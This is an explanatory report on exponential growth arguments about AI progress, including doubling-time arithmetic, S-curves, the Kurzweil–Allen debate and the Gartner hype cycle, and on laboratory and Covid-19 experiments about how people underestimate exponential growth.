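# How the Public, Journalists and Investors Receive Claims of Exponential AI Progress

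## Exponential growth, hype cycles and the argument about AI

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rely on what this report calls the growth argument. A forecaster shows that some measure of AI, such as the computing power used to train a model, has doubled at regular intervals for years, and concludes that it will soon be very large and that large changes in work and society will come with it. Many people outside the field do not believe this argument. Some misjudge the arithmetic, and others have good reasons to distrust the forecast.

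### Doubling times, straight lines and logarithmic scales

The formula for exponential growth is

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

where y₀ is the value at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Suppose the best AI model of six months ago could handle tasks that take a skilled person half an hour, and today's best model handles one-hour tasks. Someone who thinks in straight lines sees a gain of half an hour every six months. Three years contain six such periods, so the forecast is 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4 hours. Someone who thinks in doublings sets y₀ = 1 hour, d = 6 months and t = 36 months, and gets 2⁶ = 64 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time work. Both forecasts fit the two observations perfectly. Six months from now they will differ by only half an hour (1.5 hours against 2). After five years the line gives 6 hours and the doublings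 give 1,024.

In laboratory experiments, psychologists have measured how much people underestimate exponential growth because their guesses are too close to a straight line. They call this exponential growth bias. The example is modelled on a real measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The research group METR publishes the best-known chart of time horizons. OpenAI's GPT-4 is at four minutes on that chart, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

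Exponential growth looks different on ordinary and logarithmic axes. On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 32 hours to 64 is 32 times as tall as the step from 1 hour to 2. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the two steps are the same height. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/d, a straight line that rises by one unit every doubling time.

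In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil used the early Internet to show why the choice of scale matters. The general public did not notice when the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years of the 1980s, but did notice when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. An ordinary chart shows only the second jump, which seems to come from nowhere, while a logarithmic chart shows two equal steps on one line. But a logarithmic chart also makes large errors look small. A forecast of 128 hours when the true value is 64 appears no further off than a forecast of 2 hours when the true value is 1.

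### S-curves, and why early data cannot rule them out

Nothing physical grows exponentially for ever. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. The standard model for growth that meets a limit is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, define by the equation

y′(t) = k × (1 − y/L) × y

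Here y′ is the speed of growth, k is the growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is much smaller than L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is approximately y′ = k × y, which is exponential growth. At 1% of the ceiling, the bracket reduces the speed of growth by only 1%. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, the turning point, and then slows until the curve is nearly flat.

Early data therefore determine the growth rate but give almost no information about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues illustrated an extreme case with a family of curves that have ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, each growing exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling. Even with unlimited, error-free measurements from the early stretch, a forecaster could not tell which curve they came from.

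People have made such forecasts anyway, and they have tended to put the limit too early or too low. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak since then, but production has kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted that Covid-19 would infect 14.12 million people worldwide in total. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times as high. They found that a fit to early data tends to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, and they advise treating such a ceiling as a lower bound. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, likewise warns that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make the bias worse.

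*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper was published. The paper acknowledges that data alone cannot settle whether growth is exponential, but gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Recent gains came largely from training models to reason step by step, and that technique could stop producing gains, as earlier ones had. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, put the paper at the top of a mock hall of fame for premature S-curves because the next model released departed from its curve.

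Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but objects that this doesn't tell us when. For people with no theory of what drives a trend, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long in the future as it already has. In his version, a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) probability of lasting another s years. If the present era of AI began in 2019, t is 7, and the chance that the trend breaks within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance of a break within seven years is 50%. This gives skeptics a specific estimate to dispute, but the estimate depends on a start date that somebody has to choose, and Alexander admits he doesn't know what the underlying distribution means for AI.

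### Three premises that an audience can reject

To accept the growth argument, a listener has to believe that the trend is real, that it will continue, and that the measured quantity tracks something that matters. A listener can accept any two of these claims and reject the third.

Whether a trend is real depends partly on the measure. The business professor Ethan Mollick published four charts of AI test scores as evidence of exponential improvement, but Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* pointed out that all four tests have a maximum score of 100%. On one of them, GDPval, the fitted curve doubled every 237 days and would pass 100% within weeks, which is impossible because the score is the percentage of times AI beats human experts. The objection is sound for those charts, but it doesn't apply to measures with no maximum, which is why METR chose task length.

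Sandberg's work on S-curves should make people cautious both about predicting that the trend will slow and about ruling out a slowdown, because the early data fit either an exponential or an S-curve.

Writers often don't defend the third premise, that the quantity matters. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) is a typical case. It uses a doubling time of seven months, or more than threefold growth a year, to project that AI systems will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is right, but a model that finishes a task 5,000 times as long is 5,000 times as capable only if task length is the right measure of capability, and the paper concedes that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. The growth also looks exponential only in some units. The logarithm of task length rises in a straight line, and neither measure shows what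 an extra unit is worth to an employer or a patient.

If each new ability requires exponentially more computation, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear gains in what AI can do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether AI's abilities will grow linearly, exponentially or at some rate in between, but notes that scores on many tests have recently risen faster than linearly.

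### Moore's law, Kurzweil and Allen

The argument from exponential growth is older than the computer. As Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, the historian Henry Adams noticed the doubling rate of coal extraction and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The trend in coal was real, but Adams had much less evidence for extending it to thought.

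Computer chips supplied a better trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later chairman of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, and by the mid-1970s he put the doubling time at 24 months. Kurzweil entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1965, as The New Republic's *The Prophet* notes, and Moore's law became the template for Kurzweil's own. Another influence was the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued from 1983 on that a "Singularity" was coming, after which technology would change too fast for people to follow.

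Kurzweil's 2001 essay begins by complaining that people take an "intuitive linear" view of progress. They assume the present pace of change will continue, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. To counter this view, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic chart because the doubling time had fallen from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to about one.

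Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but thought computing power would keep growing exponentially. He argued that each way of building computers follows an S-curve, and when one nears its limit another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Integrated circuits were the fifth method. Computing power keeps growing across these changes, in his account, because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. He named this the law of accelerating returns. He estimated the human brain's computing power at 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. He conceded that hardware alone was not enough, and expected the software to come mainly from scanning and copying the brain.

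In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (*MIT Technology Review*, 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied that Kurzweil's laws are extrapolations that "will work until they don't". They argued that faster machines would not help without better software, which would need a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that this understanding was progressing slowly. They called the obstacle the complexity brake, meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step.

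Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*. He argued that the overall trend in research is highly predictable even though single projects are not, just as the behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though the path of one molecule is not. He also argued that Allen had confused one method with the chain of methods. When vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, research pressure grew for something else.

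The exchange settled little at the time. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, broke Allen's case into steps and concluded that he had given no measure of how fast brain science or AI was moving, so readers could not tell whether progress was too slow for a singularity by 2045. Kurzweil's wider claims have also been challenged. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, calculated that the exponential trend in historical milestones, on which singularity forecasts partly rest, should by then have produced five new milestones. He found none, though the result depends heavily on what counts as a milestone. Allen and Kurzweil both guessed wrong about how AI software would develop. The language models that followed learned from enormous quantities of text and relied on neither a scanned brain nor a finished theory of cognition.

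The history of Moore's law supports Allen's brake, the idea that each step of progress is harder than the last. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and capital to keep going. The easy discoveries are made first, and researchers in a crowded field duplicate one another's work. The curve held anyway because the industry kept increasing its effort. Whether such a trend continues depends on whether someone can keep paying for it.

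AI might change that by doing the research itself. Suppose digital researchers take two years to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The AI researcher Toby Walsh used a similar series to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If each generation of a self-improving system gains only half as much as the one before, the system never exceeds twice its original intelligence. Both outcomes are mathematically possible, so deciding between them requires evidence about how quickly research gets harder.

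### The hype cycle

People who distrust growth curves often have a different curve in mind, the Hype Cycle published by the consulting firm Gartner. It charts a new technology through five phases: an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment, and a plateau of productivity, when the mainstream adopts it. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, presented the model as a supplement to S-curves of performance and adoption, which in their view give no information about a technology's early life. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, Gartner places a technology on the curve by looking at share trading, media mentions and client enquiries, and the full cycle can take 10 to 30 years.

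The height of the hype cycle curve shows what people expect of a technology, and has no fixed relation to what the technology can do. Expectations of AI can rise or fall whether or not the time horizon keeps doubling.

Gartner's hype cycle has a poor record as a prediction. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the annual charts and published the results in December 2016 as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. His firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well." According to the digest of his findings in *Worth Reading* (2020), many of the technologies on the charts died, others progressed unnoticed, and the charts missed major technologies even as these were becoming mainstream. ACT Wiki's *Gartner Hype Cycle*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, lists blockchain, robotic process automation and the metaverse among ideas that had a compelling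 pitch but never gained mainstream adoption.

Sceptics and enthusiasts both use the hype cycle to argue about AI. Sceptics point to the peak and predict a fall, while enthusiasts respond to a crash by pointing to the recovery that comes next in the cycle. The cycle alone supports neither prediction, since some technologies never slump and others never recover. It describes a pattern that sometimes occurs, but it can't be used to predict which technologies will follow it.

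### What promises do, and who has to judge them

Sociologists of expectations study what promises do before anyone knows whether they are true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that new technologies get much of the momentum they need from promises, especially before there is a product to sell, when investors must keep funding something that has not yet proved its value. Nerlich (2017) quotes a founding article of the field that calls expectations "performative", meaning that they help bring about what they describe by attracting interest, money and allies.

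Moore's law may have helped sustain the trend it predicted. Kurzweil's essay quotes an IBM research chief who thought the law was only "a set of industry expectations and goals". Fisher and Severini see a similar loop in AI, where belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. A promise that raises enough money can therefore extend a trend for some years, but the money cannot make the measured quantity matter. When disappointed backers leave, as Brown describes in biotechnology's recurring cycles of hype and disappointment, the loss of money slows the trend.

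The public, journalists and investors all have to judge these claims, but they face different decisions. Members of the public have to choose what to study, which career to enter and what to ask of their governments, and most cannot check the data. Fisher and Severini cite research showing that people without technical training rely on metaphors and cues from prominent figures. They also quote the policy expert Helen Toner, who told the US Congress that people often dismiss talk of human-level AI in public conversation as unrealistic or "a marketing ploy", while engineers at the big companies are seriously trying to build it.

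Journalists choose which forecasts to report and how much space to give to doubt, and their incentives can favour pessimistic forecasts as well as optimistic ones. Audétat (2022) asked in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* why pessimistic stories of disruption by AI had done so well in the media. A forecast of mass unemployment can draw readers whether or not anyone thinks it likely.

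Investors have to decide what price to pay. An investor may accept that AI capabilities will keep doubling and still refuse to buy, because competition could pass the gains to customers or because the share price already reflects the forecast. Timing matters more to investors than to journalists or the public, because a fund that bets against a boom three years too early can lose its clients before it is proved right.

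## Laboratory experiments on judging exponential growth

People need some idea of where a growth curve leads before they can decide whether to trust it. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1970s, mostly on students and mostly with invented figures about pollution, savings or disease. In nearly all of these experiments, people guess too low. The size of the underestimate depends heavily on how the researcher presents the growth, and some of the low guesses may not be mistakes.

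### The pollution index

Most later work cites an experiment that William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. They showed people five yearly values of a made-up pollution index (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years after the last one. The values are the first five powers of e (about 2.718), rounded, so each is about 2.7 times the one before and the correct answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,026. Someone who instead adds the last yearly increase of 93 five more times gets 613.

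According to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave an answer below half of the correct one, and two-thirds answered below a tenth of it (about 2,200 for the series above).

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the errors with a formula. If the index grows as y = e^(bx), where x counts the years and b is the growth exponent, the correct yearly multiplier is e^b. People behave as if the multiplier were

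α × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account. The other term, α, is a general readiness to name large numbers, regardless of how fast the series grows. An unbiased person has α = β = 1. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) reports that for most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw graphs. With α = 1 and β = 0.20, the yearly multiplier for the pollution index drops from 2.72 to 1.22, and the five-year forecast drops from 22,026 to 403, which is lower than the straight-line forecast. Values of α above 1 raise the forecast, and most of the differences between people came from α. People may do worse with graphs than with numbers because the correct answer is so far off the page. On an ordinary graph that draws the last value 10 centimetres high, it would be almost 15 metres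 up.

A low β means that people hardly notice how fast something is growing. Suppose the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every six months, rising from one hour to 64 hours in three years. A person with α = 1 and β = 0.20 would expect only 2.3 hours. If the length doubled every three months instead, it would reach 4,096 hours, and the same person would expect 5.3. If the formula applies to AI as well as to pollution, a forecaster's announcement that the doubling time had halved would barely change this person's expectations.

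### More data, a pond and falling numbers

Wagenaar's formula implies that people multiply, as they should, but by too small a number. In 1977 the psychologist G. V. Jones proposed instead that they fit the simplest polynomial (a curve built from powers of time, such as t² and t³) that passes through the points they see. His account predicts higher forecasts when people see more points, because a polynomial through more points needs higher powers and climbs faster. Wagenaar and his colleague Han Timmers expected lower forecasts, because they thought that people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring values, which shrink when there are more values in between.

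Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, tested this on 128 psychology students at the University of Leiden. Some students saw the climb from 3 to 148 as three numbers (3, 20, 148), some as five and some as seven, and they had 20 seconds for each problem. The correct continuation was about 8,100. Jones's polynomials give 737 for three numbers, 2,625 for five and 4,035 for seven. The equations that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' answers give about 780, 440 and 320, so Jones's prediction was close only for the students who saw three numbers. β was near zero in every group. Students who saw fewer numbers had a stronger sense that the answer would be large, but they were no more sensitive to the rate of growth. If this holds outside the laboratory, people who follow a trend month by month will expect less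 growth than people who check it every few years.

Wagenaar and Timmers also ran experiments without numbers, based on a well-known puzzle with a counterintuitive answer, in which duckweed spreads over a pond. If the weed doubles its area every day and fills the pond on day 30, it covers half the pond on day 29 and only 3% on day 25, when the owner would see little reason to act. People underestimated growth in this form too, and they again did worse when they saw more stages of it.

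People did much better with falling series than with rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar reversed the pollution index so that it ran 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and the correct value five years later was 3. They gave 21 falling series to 35 students in Utrecht. Some students predicted the value for 1980, and the best quarter got it right. The median student's β was between 0.54 and 0.65, about three times the usual figure for rising numbers. Other students estimated when the series would reach a given level. The correct year was always 1980, and even the student three-quarters of the way down the ranking said 1980 or 1982.

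This result doesn't fit the idea that people extend a straight line, because a straight line through falling numbers soon drops below zero, whereas most of the students guessed too high. Timmers and Wagenaar thought falling numbers were easier because the large values come first and the answer cannot go below zero, so people start out in roughly the right range. They suggested that officials describe population growth as square miles per person, and inflation as the litres of petrol that a dollar buys. For AI, the equivalent would be the falling price of a fixed level of performance. Using a falling series helped less with graphs. A falling exponential curve starts steep and then flattens, while a rising one starts slowly and speeds up. Timmers and Wagenaar put one curve of each shape on a chart, sometimes flipping the chart upside down, and asked 27 students which curve would reach the edge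 first. The students chose the curve that started steep 67% of the time, although both reached the edge at the same moment.

### Confidence, calculators and household finance

People who know that their estimates of exponential growth are rough can look for help. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) tested whether people know this. The participants were 76 second-year business students at a German university who had studied compound interest and scored almost perfectly on a financial literacy test. They answered 14 questions about household finance, first in their heads and then with a pocket calculator, and earned more for accurate answers. Without the calculator, the median answer to questions about future amounts was 54% too low. After each answer, the students estimated the probability that it was within 10% of the correct value. Their average estimate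 was 37%, but only 8% of answers were that close.

The calculator raised the share of accurate answers from 11% to 89% on the simplest questions, such as the future value of a single investment, because the students knew the formula but could not work it out in their heads. On the hardest questions, about savings plans with yearly contributions, the share rose only from 2% to 10%, yet the students put their chance of being right at 59%. They offered an average of €8.52 to use the calculator on a question, slightly more than it was worth to them, and offered about the same on questions where it hardly helped. A forecast from one starting value and one doubling time is as simple as the easiest questions, so a calculator is enough to check its arithmetic, but not whether the trend will last.

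Stango and Zinman (2009, cited in Cordes et al.) found that people with a stronger exponential growth bias borrow more, save less and prefer loans and investments with shorter terms. One would expect this of people who underestimate how much savings and debts will grow. These are correlations, and households differ in many other ways, but Stango and Zinman concluded that the bias affects financial decisions separately from general financial sophistication.

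### Doubling times, intermediate steps and warnings

People estimate exponential growth more accurately from a doubling time than from the equivalent growth rate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, recruited 227 students from Swiss universities in March 2020, mainly in fields such as law, medicine and architecture, and told them that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease. Half of them read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and the other half that cases were doubling every three days. Both groups then estimated, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. The correct answer is about one million. The median answer was 15,000 in the growth-rate group and 256,000 in the doubling-time group. The estimate was too low for 90% of the growth-rate group and 67% of the doubling-time group.

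The likely reason is that the doubling time makes the calculation manageable. Thirty days contain ten doublings, or roughly a factor of a thousand, whereas hardly anyone can multiply 1.26 by itself 30 times in their head. Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, which approximates the doubling time by dividing 72 by the growth rate in percent. For 26% daily growth, it gives 2.8 days.

Students made much smaller errors when growth was slower. When cases grew by 9% a day, or doubled every eight days, the correct answer was about 13,000. The median estimate was 5,000 among students given the growth rate and 15,000 among those given the doubling time, which was slightly too high.

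Comparing two speeds of growth was the hardest task. Students were asked how many infections the country would avoid by slowing the disease's growth from 26% to 9% a day, and the correct answer was about 985,000. The median answer was 8,600 when growth was presented as a rate and 82,000 when it was presented as a doubling time. Many students gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts. Arguments about AI often take this form, with one side defending a fast trend and the other a slower one, and a listener who underestimates the gap may think the dispute is minor.

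Schonger and Sele's students guessed too low even though they knew about the bias. Media coverage of the pandemic was full of exponential growth at the time, and more than 80% of the students said that most other participants would guess too low.

Breaking a forecast into steps has helped in some experiments but not in others. In the 1970s, Wagenaar's participants did no better when they forecast year by year than when they forecast the final value directly, because they applied the same too-small multiplier at every step. But in online experiments on real Covid-19 figures, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that intermediate steps reduced the bias and raised support for social distancing (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Working in steps makes compounding easier but cannot correct a misjudged growth factor, which probably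 explains the difference. Wagenaar's participants had to work out the growth factor from a bare list of numbers, and most got it wrong. Those in the Covid-19 experiments already had the doubling time, according to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (2021).

### Why studies of logarithmic charts disagree

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether logarithmic charts help people judge exponential growth. The charts might help because they turn exponential growth into a straight line, and people are good at extending straight lines.

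The most favourable results for logarithmic charts came from Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. In April 2020 they showed 122 volunteers charts of the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Each volunteer saw both ordinary and logarithmic axes. Some vertical axes stopped at 1,000, which suited the data, and others ran to 10,000, as they would if the chart also showed a country further into its outbreak. People underestimated most with the long ordinary axis, because it makes the early curve look almost flat. With logarithmic axes, their forecasts were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by 31% a day on average, and the length of the axis made no difference. For the three fastest epidemics, forecasts from logarithmic charts were still more accurate than those from the long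 ordinary axis, but not clearly more accurate than those from an ordinary chart that fitted the data.

In a larger experiment, Ciccione and colleagues (2022) asked 521 people to make forecasts from scatterplots. People extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy. They sometimes seemed to mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which also bends upwards but much less sharply. The error was smaller among people with more mathematical knowledge, and when the graph used a logarithmic axis or showed a smooth curve instead of scattered points.

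Romano and colleagues (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their participants had much more difficulty describing and making predictions from a chart with a logarithmic scale than one with a linear scale. A 2018 study found that professional ecologists also read graphs more accurately when the axes were linear.

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier researchers had set different tasks. They showed 95 students in Vilnius the same invented case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and asked them all the same questions. The table shows the share who answered correctly.

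| Question | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two periods did Spain's cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The first three questions require people to read amounts off the chart. On the logarithmic chart, many students read the axis as linear, so they took a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to be about 500 when it was about 300. The last question requires only comparing slopes, which is easy on the logarithmic chart. Hutzler's volunteers had to extend a line after reading an explanation of both kinds of axis. Romano's participants had to describe the chart as well as forecast from it.

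The difference in tasks does not explain everything, since Romano's participants made poor predictions too. But logarithmic charts can also lead people to overestimate, so they can raise a forecast without making it more accurate. When Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked students for the number of Czech cases on day 10, the students guessed too low from the ordinary chart and too high from the logarithmic one. Romano and Ciccione had also found overestimates on logarithmic axes, in Ciccione's case when the curve was smooth.

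Two slides explaining the logarithmic axis raised the share of computer science students who read the day-6 figure correctly from 35% to 89%, but the share of language students only from 50% to 58%. Before the slides, the computer science students had done no better than the language students, although they were more confident. Putting an AI trend on a logarithmic chart makes its direction easier to see but its size harder to read, and most of the public will not have had this kind of instruction.

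### Hamann's critique of the 1975 experiment

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the legal scholar Hanjo Hamann (2022) criticizes the psychology experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria at the root of this literature. Scientists blamed the pandemic partly on people's inability to understand exponential growth, and they increasingly cited this experiment as evidence, though it was some 45 years older than the disease. Hamann argues that the experiment had critical design flaws, which nobody noticed because researchers cited the paper more often than they read it. In his view, Wagenaar and Sagaria fell for the bias they were studying when they designed the task, so their mistake supported their conclusion even though their method was unsound.

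That last step is clever, but a slip by two experimenters cannot show how common or how large the bias is. If Hamann is right about the design, the famous figures lose most of their value as evidence, including the 90% who answered below half of the correct value and the β of 0.20.

Timmers and Wagenaar had already questioned β in 1977, writing that nearly everyone had the same low value because the task was too hard for anyone to do well. They compared it to testing people's strength with a 1,000-kilogram weight that nobody can lift. Participants had to extend the pollution index, which multiplies by almost 150 in five years, by intuition. Their failure on such a steep trend doesn't show how badly they would do on a more ordinary one.

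Other experiments, in different countries and with different designs, also found that people underestimate exponential growth, so the basic finding does not depend on the 1975 experiment. Cordes and colleagues asked about savings and paid participants for accuracy, Schonger and Sele asked about an epidemic and gave the growth rate in words, and Hutzler and colleagues used charts. The size of the error varied widely. Schonger and Sele's students were off by a factor of more than 60 when they judged 26% daily growth from a growth rate, but hardly off at all when they judged 9% growth from a doubling time. People who argue that the public "cannot understand exponentials" are relying on the extreme cases.

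### When a low forecast is reasonable

A person who extends a growing series cautiously may miscalculate the series but still predict real growth correctly, because most real exponentials level off. Forecasters call this habit trend damping, and some statistical methods do it deliberately by shrinking the projected growth a little at each step. Schonger and Sele themselves say that exponential models can describe processes such as epidemics and the spread of new technologies "at least for some periods of time". Sandberg's point that early data rarely reveal the ceiling also holds for renewable energy. Rypdal (2017) examined published claims that the record of installed solar and wind power already revealed a limit to their growth, and showed that the data were insufficient to distinguish an exponential curve from an S-curve.

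Even modest damping lowers the forecast greatly. If a participant expects the growth exponent of the pollution index to shrink by a fifth every year, the five-year forecast is about 2,200 instead of 22,026. Two-thirds of the 1975 answers were below 2,200. If the exponent halves every year, the forecast is about 400, close to what the formula gives for a β of 0.20. Either assumption would be reasonable for a real pollutant, which governments might regulate.

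Wagenaar and Timmers tried to rule this out in 1978 by asking what value the process would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". But people are used to things that stop growing, and may lower their guesses out of habit despite the instructions. With an open-ended series such as the pollution index, researchers can't tell whether a low forecast reflects an expectation that growth will slow or a misjudgment of exponential growth.

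Other experiments can separate deliberate damping from bad arithmetic, and they point to bad arithmetic. Cordes's students answered questions about investments that grew at a stated rate. A calculator raised their accuracy on the simple questions from 11% to 89%, which it would not have done if they had been damping on purpose. Schonger and Sele's two groups read about the same epidemic and had the same reasons to expect it to slow down, but the median forecast was 256,000 in the group given the doubling time and 15,000 in the other. In Hutzler's curves, growth had already slowed from 100% on the first day to between 22% and 29% at the end, and people still guessed too low from ordinary charts.

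People may make low forecasts about AI because they are cautious or because they miscalculate exponential growth, and the calculator may help distinguish these causes. Those who miscalculated should raise their forecasts after seeing the calculation. Those who keep their low forecasts doubt that the trend will continue, and a clearer explanation of doubling will not address that doubt.

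## Covid-19 and the public understanding of exponential growth

Most laboratory studies of exponential growth used quantities that participants had no reason to care about. In early 2020, people had to judge a real exponential trend, the spread of Covid-19, while the news reported daily case counts and governments asked them to stay at home because of the projected rise in cases. During those weeks, psychologists and pollsters studied whether people who understood exponential growth were more willing to act on it.

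### Three experiments in March 2020

Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran the three studies in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

In the first study, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the past five days, 17 to 21 March. Their average answers rose in almost a straight line. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Caution about the future cannot explain this error, because participants were estimating past cases. Imperfect memory of the news might explain part of it.

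In the second study, half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, when the number of patients "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". These participants' guesses about the past week curved upwards more than the other half's, though still not enough, and they supported social distancing more.

The third study comes closest to testing arithmetic alone. All participants read the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half of them first wrote down four intermediate forecasts, three days apart. This group's final forecasts were 173% higher on average, and its members gave more support to distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from working through the doublings.

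Lammers and colleagues reported p-values for the two changes in support (0.019 and 0.024) but not the size of either. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. Even a small shift in opinion can produce a low p-value if enough people take part.

### How much support rose

Sebastian Jäckle and Felix Ettensperger adapted the third study in November 2020 for a German replication, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*. They analysed answers from 124 political science students, most of them in their first semester. The students all read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number on 9 April without a calculator. Half of them also read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and had space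 to write down the steps. Their average estimate was 142% higher than the other half's.

The students then rated four policies on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who had received the help rated limits on social contact about 0.8 points higher. Their ratings of restaurant closures, compulsory masks and part-remote schooling did not differ clearly from the other group's. Jäckle and Ettensperger find this plausible because everyone can see how fewer contacts slow a virus, while most people already accepted masks. But testing four policies raises the chance that at least one will show a difference by luck. The p-values for contact limits were 0.037 and 0.013, depending on the method. Both exceed the 0.0125 threshold set by the strictest common correction for four tests, the second only narrowly. The best available estimate of the effect on opinion is therefore modest, and it comes from a small sample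 of students who gave their ratings minutes after the exercise.

The help made the calculation easier, but it also implied that the doubling would continue for another 15 days, which the other group had to assume. Jäckle and Ettensperger acknowledge this problem but think the hint had little effect, because by November 2020 nearly everyone in Germany had heard that the virus spread exponentially.

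They also re-examined the American data and concluded that 10% to 15% of the Mechanical Turk participants had probably not read the question properly or answered at random. Careless answers pushed the estimates upwards in this task, so the 173% figure is less reliable than it looks. The similar German result still suggests the effect on forecasts is real.

### Correct sums and wrong forecasts

The correct answer to the German students' task was 1.6 million cases, which is 50,000 doubled five times. *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the actual count as 506,000 on 10 April, one day after the target date. A student who drew a straight line through the two starting numbers would have answered 175,000, just over a third of the actual count, while the exponential answer was more than three times the actual count.

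The doubling slowed at least partly because people changed their behaviour. Popular Science reported research on US states in which new cases doubled every 3.2 days before distancing measures and every 7.7 days after three weeks of them. Over 15 days, cases would multiply by about 26 at the first rate and about 4 at the second. Healthcare in Europe's *Social distancing* describes a model by Dirk Brockmann and Benjamin Maier that explained the earlier slowdown in China in a similar way. A warning about an epidemic can thus prompt people to act in ways that help make it wrong, whereas a promise about a technology can attract the money that keeps the trend going.

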